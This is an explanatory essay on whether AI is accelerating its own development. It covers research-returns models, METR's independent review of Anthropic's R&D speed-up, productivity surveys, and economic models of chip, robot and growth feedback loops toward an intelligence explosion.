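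Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the trade-off in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used records from leading AI companies to see how the mix of researchers and compute changed with their relative prices. In their basic model, researchers and compute were substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of the leading models, which makes a full-sized experiment more expensive, the two became complements. The same data support opposite conclusions about whether compute is a bottleneck, depending on what counts as an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

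Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose work is the source of the estimates of 1.5 and 2.5 times in the table, provide some separate evidence that size matters. They found that improvements in pretraining had helped large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of what this could mean, in which a new method only helps once a model's training compute is large enough to use it. If AI researchers then discovered a long series of brilliant methods while the supply of compute stayed fixed, capability would increase to the level that compute allowed and then stop rising.

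However, researchers may have favored large models by choice. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they had little reason to look for methods that work best with a fixed amount. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for such methods and find them. Nobody has tested this, because compute has never stopped growing for long enough.

Even with unlimited experiments, a large number of AI researchers might be less useful than the equations assume. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, reviewed tests of AI agents working in parallel in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026). He found that adding agents solved problems faster but did much less to help with harder problems, and that the gains sometimes seemed to stop. The gains were far below what models of an intelligence explosion assume for a hundred agents, and the gap became enormous when he extrapolated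 to a billion.

This is only indirect evidence for a low λ. Naam mostly compares how well a group and a single agent solve the same hard problem, whereas λ describes the output of a whole field, where researchers can work on thousands of separate problems. Kirk-Giannini and his critic disagreed about the many copies of Ava because of the same difference. Naam says that there is less experimental data than he would like and that the returns may change. In his introduction to the post, the economics writer Noah Smith mentions a case that points the other way, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Many people attribute that solution to a large swarm of agents.

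Companies could settle some of these questions themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, using AI labour in place of human labour to save money. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill also call for experiments in their 2025 article, *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*.

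### The 15% threshold

The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all the research. While people still do much of it, we need to know how much a better AI system adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply three quantities, and self-sustaining acceleration requires the product to exceed 1:

- the returns to research, r
- how much research effort rises when AI capability rises
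- how much capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining the results of many benchmarks. The relation between compute and index scores suggests that raising the score by one point takes an efficiency gain of roughly 15%. This assumes that better methods and more compute raise the score in the same way, which may not be true if new methods work best in large models. If r is 1, then after a 15% efficiency gain, continuing to progress at the same rate takes 15% more research effort. So if a one-point improvement in AI adds at least 15% to research effort, the loop sustains its own acceleration. If it adds less, research is still faster than it would be without AI, but growth will slow unless people or chips are added from outside.

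In their example, Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, scores one point higher than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

One estimate of how close companies might be covers the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent. Studies at the time had not established that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. That works out to a gain of about 9% per point. An average of 15% would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

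Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It is based on people's own impressions and concerns the work of human staff, who are only one of the inputs to research. It also comes from Anthropic's report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it doesn't quite correspond to the 16-point increase. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over 16 points would be only 2% to 4% per point.

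The threshold is uncertain too. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, the highest estimate in the table, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% they calculated. If r is 0.8, the threshold rises to about 18%. Their conclusion that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration therefore depends on the value of r, which nobody knows well. It is still a reasonable reading of the evidence, particularly as the main input to the 9% figure is probably too high.

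As a further check, another of their formulas treats AI labour as the compute that runs AI researchers, adjusted for how capable those researchers are. The value of one more index point then depends on the share of its research budget that a company spends on running AI. A 2023 study of the trade-off between training a model for longer and letting it compute for longer implies that each point is worth 15% to 30% more AI labour. At the upper figure, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers before it reached the threshold. At the lower figure, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. The study is old and the conversion is crude, but the calculation shows why it would be useful for companies to publish this share.

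### Is the loop getting stronger?

Cunningham and colleagues think that each improvement in AI probably helps research more than the last. They point out that among OpenAI's language models, the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which was of little use to researchers. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for running AI on internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, but its growth suggests that the company found such work increasingly worth the compute.

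A rising trend matters because the 9% is an average over all 16 points. Suppose the first point added nothing and each later one added a little more than the last. The final point would then add about 17%, and the loop would already have crossed the threshold, even though the average was well below it. If the true productivity gain was twofold instead of fourfold, the final point would add only about 9%. We can't determine which is right from the average. Comparing research teams that use a new model with teams that still use the old one would be more informative.

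Naam is more sceptical, estimating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it would have to be less than twice as strong. Much of that difference could come from their estimates of how much AI helps researchers, because the gains in METR's survey would leave the loop 3.5 to 7 times too weak, which overlaps with Naam's range. Naam accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

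The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas examined this question in November 2026 in *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of progress had required more research spending than the one before. They also estimated an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

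Their result is evidence against the assumption that the difficulty of AI research stays constant, but the models above already assume that it rises. Evidence that the research effort needed for progress grows faster than the effort AI can add would count against those models. Past spending is only partial evidence of this, because people did nearly all the research for most of the period. If a company can replace expensive human work with cheaper AI work, its costs may rise more slowly until it runs short of whatever AI can't replace.

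Smith reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sees a reason to expect AI to become much better at research fairly soon. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. In both fields, developers can check answers and let a system practise thousands of times. This is truer of some parts of AI research than others. A program can quickly test whether new code runs a model faster, but testing whether a new model design is better may take a long and expensive training run.

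Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to produce growth spurts. If AI can reduce one half of the compute needed to train and run a model but not the other, progress may accelerate for a while as the first half shrinks. But even if AI eliminated that half, overall efficiency would only double.

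## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Until late 2026, most of the evidence on this question came from AI companies describing their own work. Then Anthropic let METR examine its internal data for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

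METR had not expected much acceleration. Its staff thought other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to produce a large speed-up, because returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing compute. According to the newsletter thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress this year to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast as before.

### What METR measured

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the work. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, including results for unreleased Anthropic models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

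The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Researchers need such an index because a single benchmark is useful only for a while, between the time when every model fails it and the time when every model passes. The index relies on a method from the design of school and university exams. A statistical model gives each AI system an ability and each question a difficulty, and it chooses the values that best explain which systems got which questions right. Epoch AI gives the formula it used for a similar index of mathematics:

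probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. If a is 1, a system whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. One more unit of ability raises that to 73%, and two more units raise it to 88%. Epoch then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150.

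A straight line on this scale represents exponential progress. If each point takes a 15% gain in efficiency, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, then rising ten points a year takes a fourfold gain in efficiency every year (or the same gain from extra compute), and rising twenty points takes a sixteenfold gain. If the line gets steeper once and then stays straight, progress is still exponential but faster, and it is super-exponential only while the line keeps getting steeper.

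METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval allows for noise in the data but assumes that METR's method of analysis was right. Other methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and a result of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

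When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

The benchmarks are also close to saturation, meaning the best models already answer most questions correctly. In the formula above, an improvement from 98% to 99% counts as much as one from 50% to 67%, so a handful of questions, some of which may contain mistakes, can change a leading model's score considerably.

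Outsiders also cannot check the most important data points, which come from three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* thezvi notes that, with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. Anthropic had already estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model (the company's report on what the model can do and how safe it is). METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

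### An earlier acceleration with another cause

Seven months earlier, Epoch AI had looked for acceleration in public data in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It used four measures: the Epoch index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an Epoch index built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola. A flexible curve can fit old data well and still predict badly, so Epoch fitted the curves only to data before a cut-off date and checked their predictions for the following six months. It then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the test.

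On three of the four measures, accelerating curves predicted better than a single straight line. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the test can't show exactly how growth is speeding up, or whether any measure is heading for a singularity.

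A single straight line fit the WeirdML results best. On WeirdML, models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies have not trained their models for such conditions. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace is hard to detect. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and companies can easily train their models to do better.

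Progress can therefore speed up a great deal without AI doing much of the research. Reasoning models came from new training methods and from letting models compute for longer before answering, and people could have introduced both without help from AI. In the best-fitting version, progress then followed a new straight line, as it would after a single large improvement in method. Anthropic's acceleration must have another cause, because reasoning models appeared during METR's comparison period and, if anything, would have made that period's progress look faster. But that cause could also be a better method rather than a feedback loop.

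### How much of it comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, but calls that figure very uncertain. If Anthropic's old pace was 1 and its present pace is 2, AI adds 0.8, and the pace would be 1.2 without it. If the present pace is 1.3, AI adds about 0.24, and if it is 3, AI adds 1.6.

The public evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is mostly indirect. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. Interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. But AI use and the pace of progress could have risen together for separate reasons. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. It also warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been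 unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration.

Employees told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and does not replace them. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although some researchers saw early signs that this would change.

The stronger evidence is not public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything non-public, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, both of which outsiders would need to estimate returns to research. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development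 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He also promised a report of Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

Full publication might not have settled the matter. METR says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine them. METR also disclosed smaller problems with independence. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company. The person turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

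*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an Anthropic risk report from August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Anthropic had a reason to want a high estimate, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors like fast progress, but it also had reasons to want a low one, since its chief executive had called for the industry to slow down and a doubling mattered under the company's own safety rules.

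The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 likewise found no sustained doubling, and thezvi gives its estimate as at least 1.5. METR says that the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. With a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, nobody can say with much assurance whether the company is above or below 2, which makes 2 a poor threshold if a company's obligations depend on the difference between 1.97 and 2.

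### Do researchers really work that much faster?

People give much larger numbers when they estimate their own gains. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

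A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be true. In the cube-root example from the previous section, where compute stays fixed, 12 times as much labour raises research effort only about 2.3 times. The polls are therefore consistent with METR's estimate, but they give it little support, because a company whose staff were really four times as productive would also fit METR's range.

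Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a fourfold productivity gain from AI very unlikely. Taken literally, such a gain would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if every technical employee could instead do everything, including thinking and attending meetings, at four times the normal speed. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size and the wording of its questions, and said that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

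METR has good reason to distrust such surveys. In a 2025 trial, it asked 16 experienced open-source programmers to complete 246 tasks and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. The trial used AI tools from early 2025, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data on how AI accelerates developers. Such trials are also getting harder to run, because many programmers no longer want to do half their tasks without AI. Those who refuse probably gain the most from AI, so a trial without them would understate the benefit.

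The gains of 1.4 to 2 times in the previous section come from a survey that METR (2026) published in May, and they measure the value of people's work. The typical respondent reported a larger gain in speed, of three times. Someone who finishes three times as many tasks may be adding ones that were not worth doing before. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. The March 2025 estimate refers to about the time of METR's trial, when experienced programmers also thought AI was helping them but it was slowing them down. The trend may be more reliable than the individual estimates, provided people have not become more inclined to overestimate.

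Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. The company says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how the eightfold increase in code affects research output. If coding is half of a researcher's job and output rises with the square root of the amount of code, eight times as much code would mean 2.8 times as much research. Kwa compared several economic models, and the gain from coding agents exceeded a factor of 2 in all of them. But he assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is doubtful when agents can write long programs at almost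 no cost. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

These reports at least show how quickly the work has changed. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes Anthropic's August 2025 survey of 132 of its engineers, who said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their tasks to Claude, mostly the tedious ones.

### The research AI can lead

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", with people supervising. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so this figure also comes from inside the company, and partly from the systems being assessed. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Six months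 of data are weak evidence for this projection, particularly if companies automate the easiest work first.

The 26% also can't explain a doubling by itself. Suppose the shares reflect how long the work used to take, and people do the other 74% at their old speed. Even if Claude finished its part instantly, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. If METR is right about the size of AI's contribution, much of it must come from helping with work that people still lead, as Anthropic's employees said in the interviews.

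In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested how AI handles a whole research project. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

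Two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic's later internal models may do better. But the test separates two abilities that counts of code don't distinguish, since an agent can write and run everything a project needs and still fail to produce research that an expert accepts. If engineering takes a company almost no human effort, its researchers' judgement becomes the scarce input, and more agents will help only as long as people can check and direct them.

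OpenAI's figures also provide some contrary evidence. Naam reads the company's results on real research tasks as flat, which is hard to reconcile with a feedback loop that is quickly getting stronger. Such tasks are closer to a researcher's job than most benchmarks are. However, the results are from OpenAI rather than Anthropic, and Naam was writing before METR had seen the latest of Anthropic's new models. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

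For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Seventeen described roughly the same path from assistance to autonomy. AI would first make researchers faster, then handle parts of a project while people kept control of its direction, and finally carry out the whole research cycle. One professor expected people to become the bottleneck at that point, and companies to try to remove them "by all means". On METR's evidence, Anthropic is somewhere between the first two stages.

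Beyond that path, the researchers disagreed, with those at universities more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion demandingly, as exponential growth that eventually continues without any human involvement. Company researchers know more about unreleased models, but they may have joined these companies because they already believed in rapid progress. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This is weak evidence about the profession as a whole, since the interviewers had invited 182 people and found many of the 25 through papers on the subject or through recommendations.

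Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer, half thought that companies would keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. The most common reason was competitive advantage. Ten researchers also mentioned compute, because chips that serve customers can't run research at the same time. If companies do keep these models to themselves, public benchmarks will increasingly lag behind what companies are using, and outsiders will need the kind of access METR had to know how fast the field is moving.

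### Why a faster pace may not sustain itself

A feedback loop can double the pace of progress and still depend entirely on outside inputs. Suppose new chips and staff add 10 points to the index, and the better models then do enough extra research to add another 5. Those 5 points lead to 2.5 more, then 1.25, and so on, for a total of 20 points, twice what the outside inputs would have produced alone. But if the company stopped adding chips and staff, the later gains would soon shrink to nothing. The loop sustains itself only if each 10 points lead to at least 10 more.

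METR's finding therefore does not establish self-sustaining acceleration, even if AI caused all of the speed-up. METR showed only that training compute had not begun to grow faster, so it could still have been growing. The company's supply of compute and the number of people using it can keep driving progress while AI multiplies their effect.

Judging by METR's own figures, the loop still seems to have been well short of the necessary strength. On Epoch's scale, the leading models gained 20 points in the roughly fourteen months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so two years at that earlier rate would add roughly 35 points. If AI raised Anthropic's pace from 1.2 to 2 over those 35 points, it added about 1.5% per point on average, compared with the 15% threshold from the previous section. Allowing for duplicated effort might raise this to 2.5%. The calculation is crude, and the latest models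 have probably added more than the earlier ones. But the loop could have reached the threshold only if nearly all of the gain came from the last few points.

The clearest test would be to hold the numbers of researchers and chips fixed and see whether progress speeds up or slows down. The table below continues the two examples from the previous section, in which AI does all the research and returns to research (r) are either 1.2 or 0.7. Both companies are gaining 10 points a year when their outside inputs stop growing, and each point again requires a 15% gain in efficiency.

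| Years after inputs stop growing | Points a year if r = 1.2 | Points a year if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 11.6 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 13.9 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 17.2 | 6.1 |

At the start, the two companies look identical, no matter how much faster they are than a year earlier. After a year, each company's pace has changed by less than 20%, which would be hard to detect with measurements as uncertain as METR's. After three years, one is progressing almost three times as fast as the other.

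No leading company is likely to stop buying chips for three years to run this test. A weaker test is to watch the pace of progress while outside inputs keep growing at a steady rate. If AI has given Anthropic a single large boost, the pace should level off at around twice the old one, or drift back down as ideas get harder to find. If the pace keeps rising from one generation of models to the next, the feedback loop is getting stronger, though it could still be too weak to sustain itself. METR says its estimate may be too low, partly because there were signs that some growth rates had recently increased again.

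METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress over the next twelve months, including limits on algorithms, data, and compute for training or experiments, and found no significant ones. It is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Outsiders would need regular figures for research staff, experimental compute and efficiency gains to tell whether faster progress came from a stronger feedback loop or a larger budget. Anthropic gave METR records of this kind, but much of what METR learned from them is in the non-public part of the report.

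## Could the feedback spread to chips, factories and the economy?

Anthropic's faster progress still depends on a growing supply of chips, which people design and manufacture. If AI took over that work too, computing power would become part of the feedback. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes three loops by what AI improves. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms for existing chips. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, and existing factories make them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories, which make more chips. The cycle times below are rough figures for current technology.

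| | Software | Chip design | Production of chips and robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a cycle | weeks to months, to train a new model | a year or more, to design a chip and start making it in volume | several years, to build a chip factory |
| Main inputs | researchers, experiments, data | designers, prototypes, existing factories | machines, materials, energy, manual labour |
| What sets the ceiling | the most efficient algorithms possible | the physics of computation | energy, materials and waste heat |

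The production loop requires AI to replace physical as well as mental labour. *The Industrial Explosion* expects this to happen in stages. At first, AI would direct human workers. It estimates that this alone could raise physical output about tenfold, with workers twice as productive, organisations three times as well run and twice as many people in manual jobs. Robots would then take over the physical work, and a set of robot factories could build a copy of itself in about a year. Much later, machines might assemble things on a very small scale. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses standard data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, a similar speed to that of the robot stage.

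These figures describe a robot economy that is already running, and building one could take much longer. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot production currently doubles about every three years, though the rate varies widely by type of robot. The supply of high-precision gears would limit humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output. At the average pace, manufacturers would need 15 years to reach that limit. To go much faster, they would first have to build new factories.

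Money also connects the loops, even without robots. More capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of this economic loop adds to that of the research loop. Suppose a gain in AI leads to 0.6 of a further gain through better research and 0.5 through extra chips and data. The total is 1.1, so the acceleration can sustain itself, although neither route could sustain it alone. Individual companies already benefit from this loop, but AI developers still pay for most of their expansion with investors' money. The larger economic loops are also slower, so they may make an acceleration possible without making it sudden.

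### When thinking becomes almost free

Suppose an economy uses two inputs, thinking (T) and physical work (W), and starts with one unit of each. AI then makes thinking so cheap that its supply rises enormously, while the supply of physical work stays the same. The effect on output depends on how well thinking can replace physical work.

| Supply of thinking | Output if they are poor substitutes: 2/(1/T + 1/W) | Intermediate case: √(TW) | Output if they are perfect substitutes: (T + W)/2 |
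|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 1,000 | 500,000 |

When the inputs are poor substitutes, even unlimited thinking can at most double output, because physical work becomes the bottleneck. If physical work then also rose tenfold, output would rise almost tenfold. Charles Jones calls inputs that limit output in this way weak links.

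Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this idea into a model of automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). Production in their model requires many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. As machines make the automated tasks cheap, a growing share of spending goes to the tasks that only people can do, much as live teaching and nursing have become expensive compared with manufactured goods. Companies can therefore keep automating the remaining tasks forever, eventually leaving people with almost none, while the economy grows at a steady rate. This may help explain why a century and a half of automation has not sped up growth in the leading economies.

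Aghion and his co-authors also show how automation could produce explosive growth. If machines do every task in production, they can build more machines without human labor. Output is then proportional to the number of machines, and better technology raises the growth rate. If technology improves at a steady percentage rate, output grows faster than exponentially but never reaches infinity.

A finite-time singularity becomes possible if machines take over research, even while people still help to produce goods. Better technology raises output, society invests part of the extra output in machines, and those machines do more research. In the symbols used earlier, the condition is

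r > 1 − α

where r is the returns to research and α measures how strongly output responds to the number of machines. A typical value of α is a third, so r has to exceed two-thirds. The estimate of r for the American economy, from the work on whether ideas are getting harder to find, was only about a third. Taken at face value, that means automating research alone would not cause an explosion. But α rises as machines take over production as well. If it reached 0.7, the threshold would fall to 0.3, and an r of a third would be enough. Returns that are too low for an explosion in today's economy could therefore be high enough in one where robots do most of the work.

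This calculation is rough because it uses one value of r for everything from medicine to farming, and the model has no minimum generation time. But it helps explain why economists who agree that ideas are getting harder to find can still disagree about explosive growth. They may expect different amounts of automation outside the laboratory.

### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of such a change in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He defined an economic singularity as a point after which advances in computing would make growth accelerate sharply. His tests depend on how spending changes as computing gets cheaper. In the table above, after the supply of thinking rises tenfold, thinking earns 9% of all income if it is a poor substitute for physical work, but 91% if it is a perfect one. So if a singularity is approaching, the share of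 spending that goes to computing should be rising.

This means consumers should spend a growing share of their money on information goods as the prices fall. In production, owners of capital should receive a growing share of income, computers and software should make up a growing share of capital, and productivity should grow faster. Most of the tests were negative. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital had risen, but so slowly that a singularity would still be many decades away on those trends.

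Nordhaus's data mostly predate the current AI boom, and economic statistics would lag behind a change that began inside a few AI companies. His results are good evidence that the economy had not begun to accelerate, but weaker evidence about what AI will do later. More recent data don't show a general acceleration either. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

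### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by contrast, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think that AI able to replace human researchers would more likely than not produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At that pace, the first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

Their argument begins with human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year. They estimated that the number of AI systems companies could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running each one fell tenfold and the computing power available for running them grew 2.5-fold. Once AI does as much research as people, total research effort will therefore start growing at roughly the AI rate.

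They calculate that fitting a century of progress into ten years would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold. Their conservative scenario assumes that training runs have stopped growing, that AI does not accelerate its own software progress, and that other improvements have slowed. Even then, research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which is enough for more than 300 years of progress at the current rate.

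Jones's equation from earlier gives similar numbers. If human research would otherwise have kept growing at 4% a year, and no researchers duplicate one another's work (λ = 1), fitting a century of progress into a decade requires research effort to grow about 900-fold. If duplication lowers λ to 0.5, it requires about 27,000-fold growth. The rate at which ideas get harder to find does not affect these figures, because researchers have to find the same ideas either way. The conservative scenario is far above both thresholds, so duplicated work alone would not overturn the estimate.

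The inputs are uncertain too. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, but the 90% confidence interval they cite for 2022 to 2024 runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. Their conservative scenario again leaves a wide margin, since it assumes no growth in training compute.

Weak links are a more serious problem. If thinking substitutes for experiments as poorly as in the table's first case, ten million times as much thinking cannot triple the pace of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by requiring another tenfold increase in research effort. This assumes that experiments are not a strict bottleneck and that enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of them.

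MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to think the bottleneck is not strict. AI systems could do the equivalent of millions of years of human work planning and analysing the most useful experiments. They could also reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and attract more investment in laboratories and robots. These are good reasons to expect much faster progress in fields where researchers now choose experiments badly or leave data unused. These reasons apply less where results take time, as in a ten-year trial of whether a drug prevents disease.

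They also argue that progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for a standstill in medicine. That holds if progress is measured by counting discoveries, but people can't use a theorem in place of a drug. A century of progress concentrated in theoretical subjects would change the world much less than the last century did.

### Faster AI research in a slow economy

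AI research could accelerate without speeding up other work at all. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, the ability to improve AI algorithms, from broad capability, which covers everything else of economic value. The software loop needs only narrow capability. If each doubling of algorithmic efficiency added half as much to broad capability as the previous one, broad capability would level off however fast the algorithms improved.

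AI improves fastest where a program can check its answers, so it might solve old problems in mathematics and find new materials by calculation while remaining much less useful for managing a hospital or settling a dispute. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They add that the gap between these kinds of work might close suddenly. For instance, a system optimizing only its benchmark scores could discover an algorithm that learns new work from very few examples.

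AI could also spread through the economy by getting cheaper, without becoming more capable. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, AI work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. They call the result "Cognitive Industrialization", which would be a large economic change but not an intelligence explosion.

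### From human level to superintelligence

The report's title refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Genewein and colleagues mean a system about as capable as a typical person on most mental tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI). They set the bar for ASI very high. It must reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They describe four routes from one to the other:

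- scaling up computing, models and data
- new kinds of algorithm
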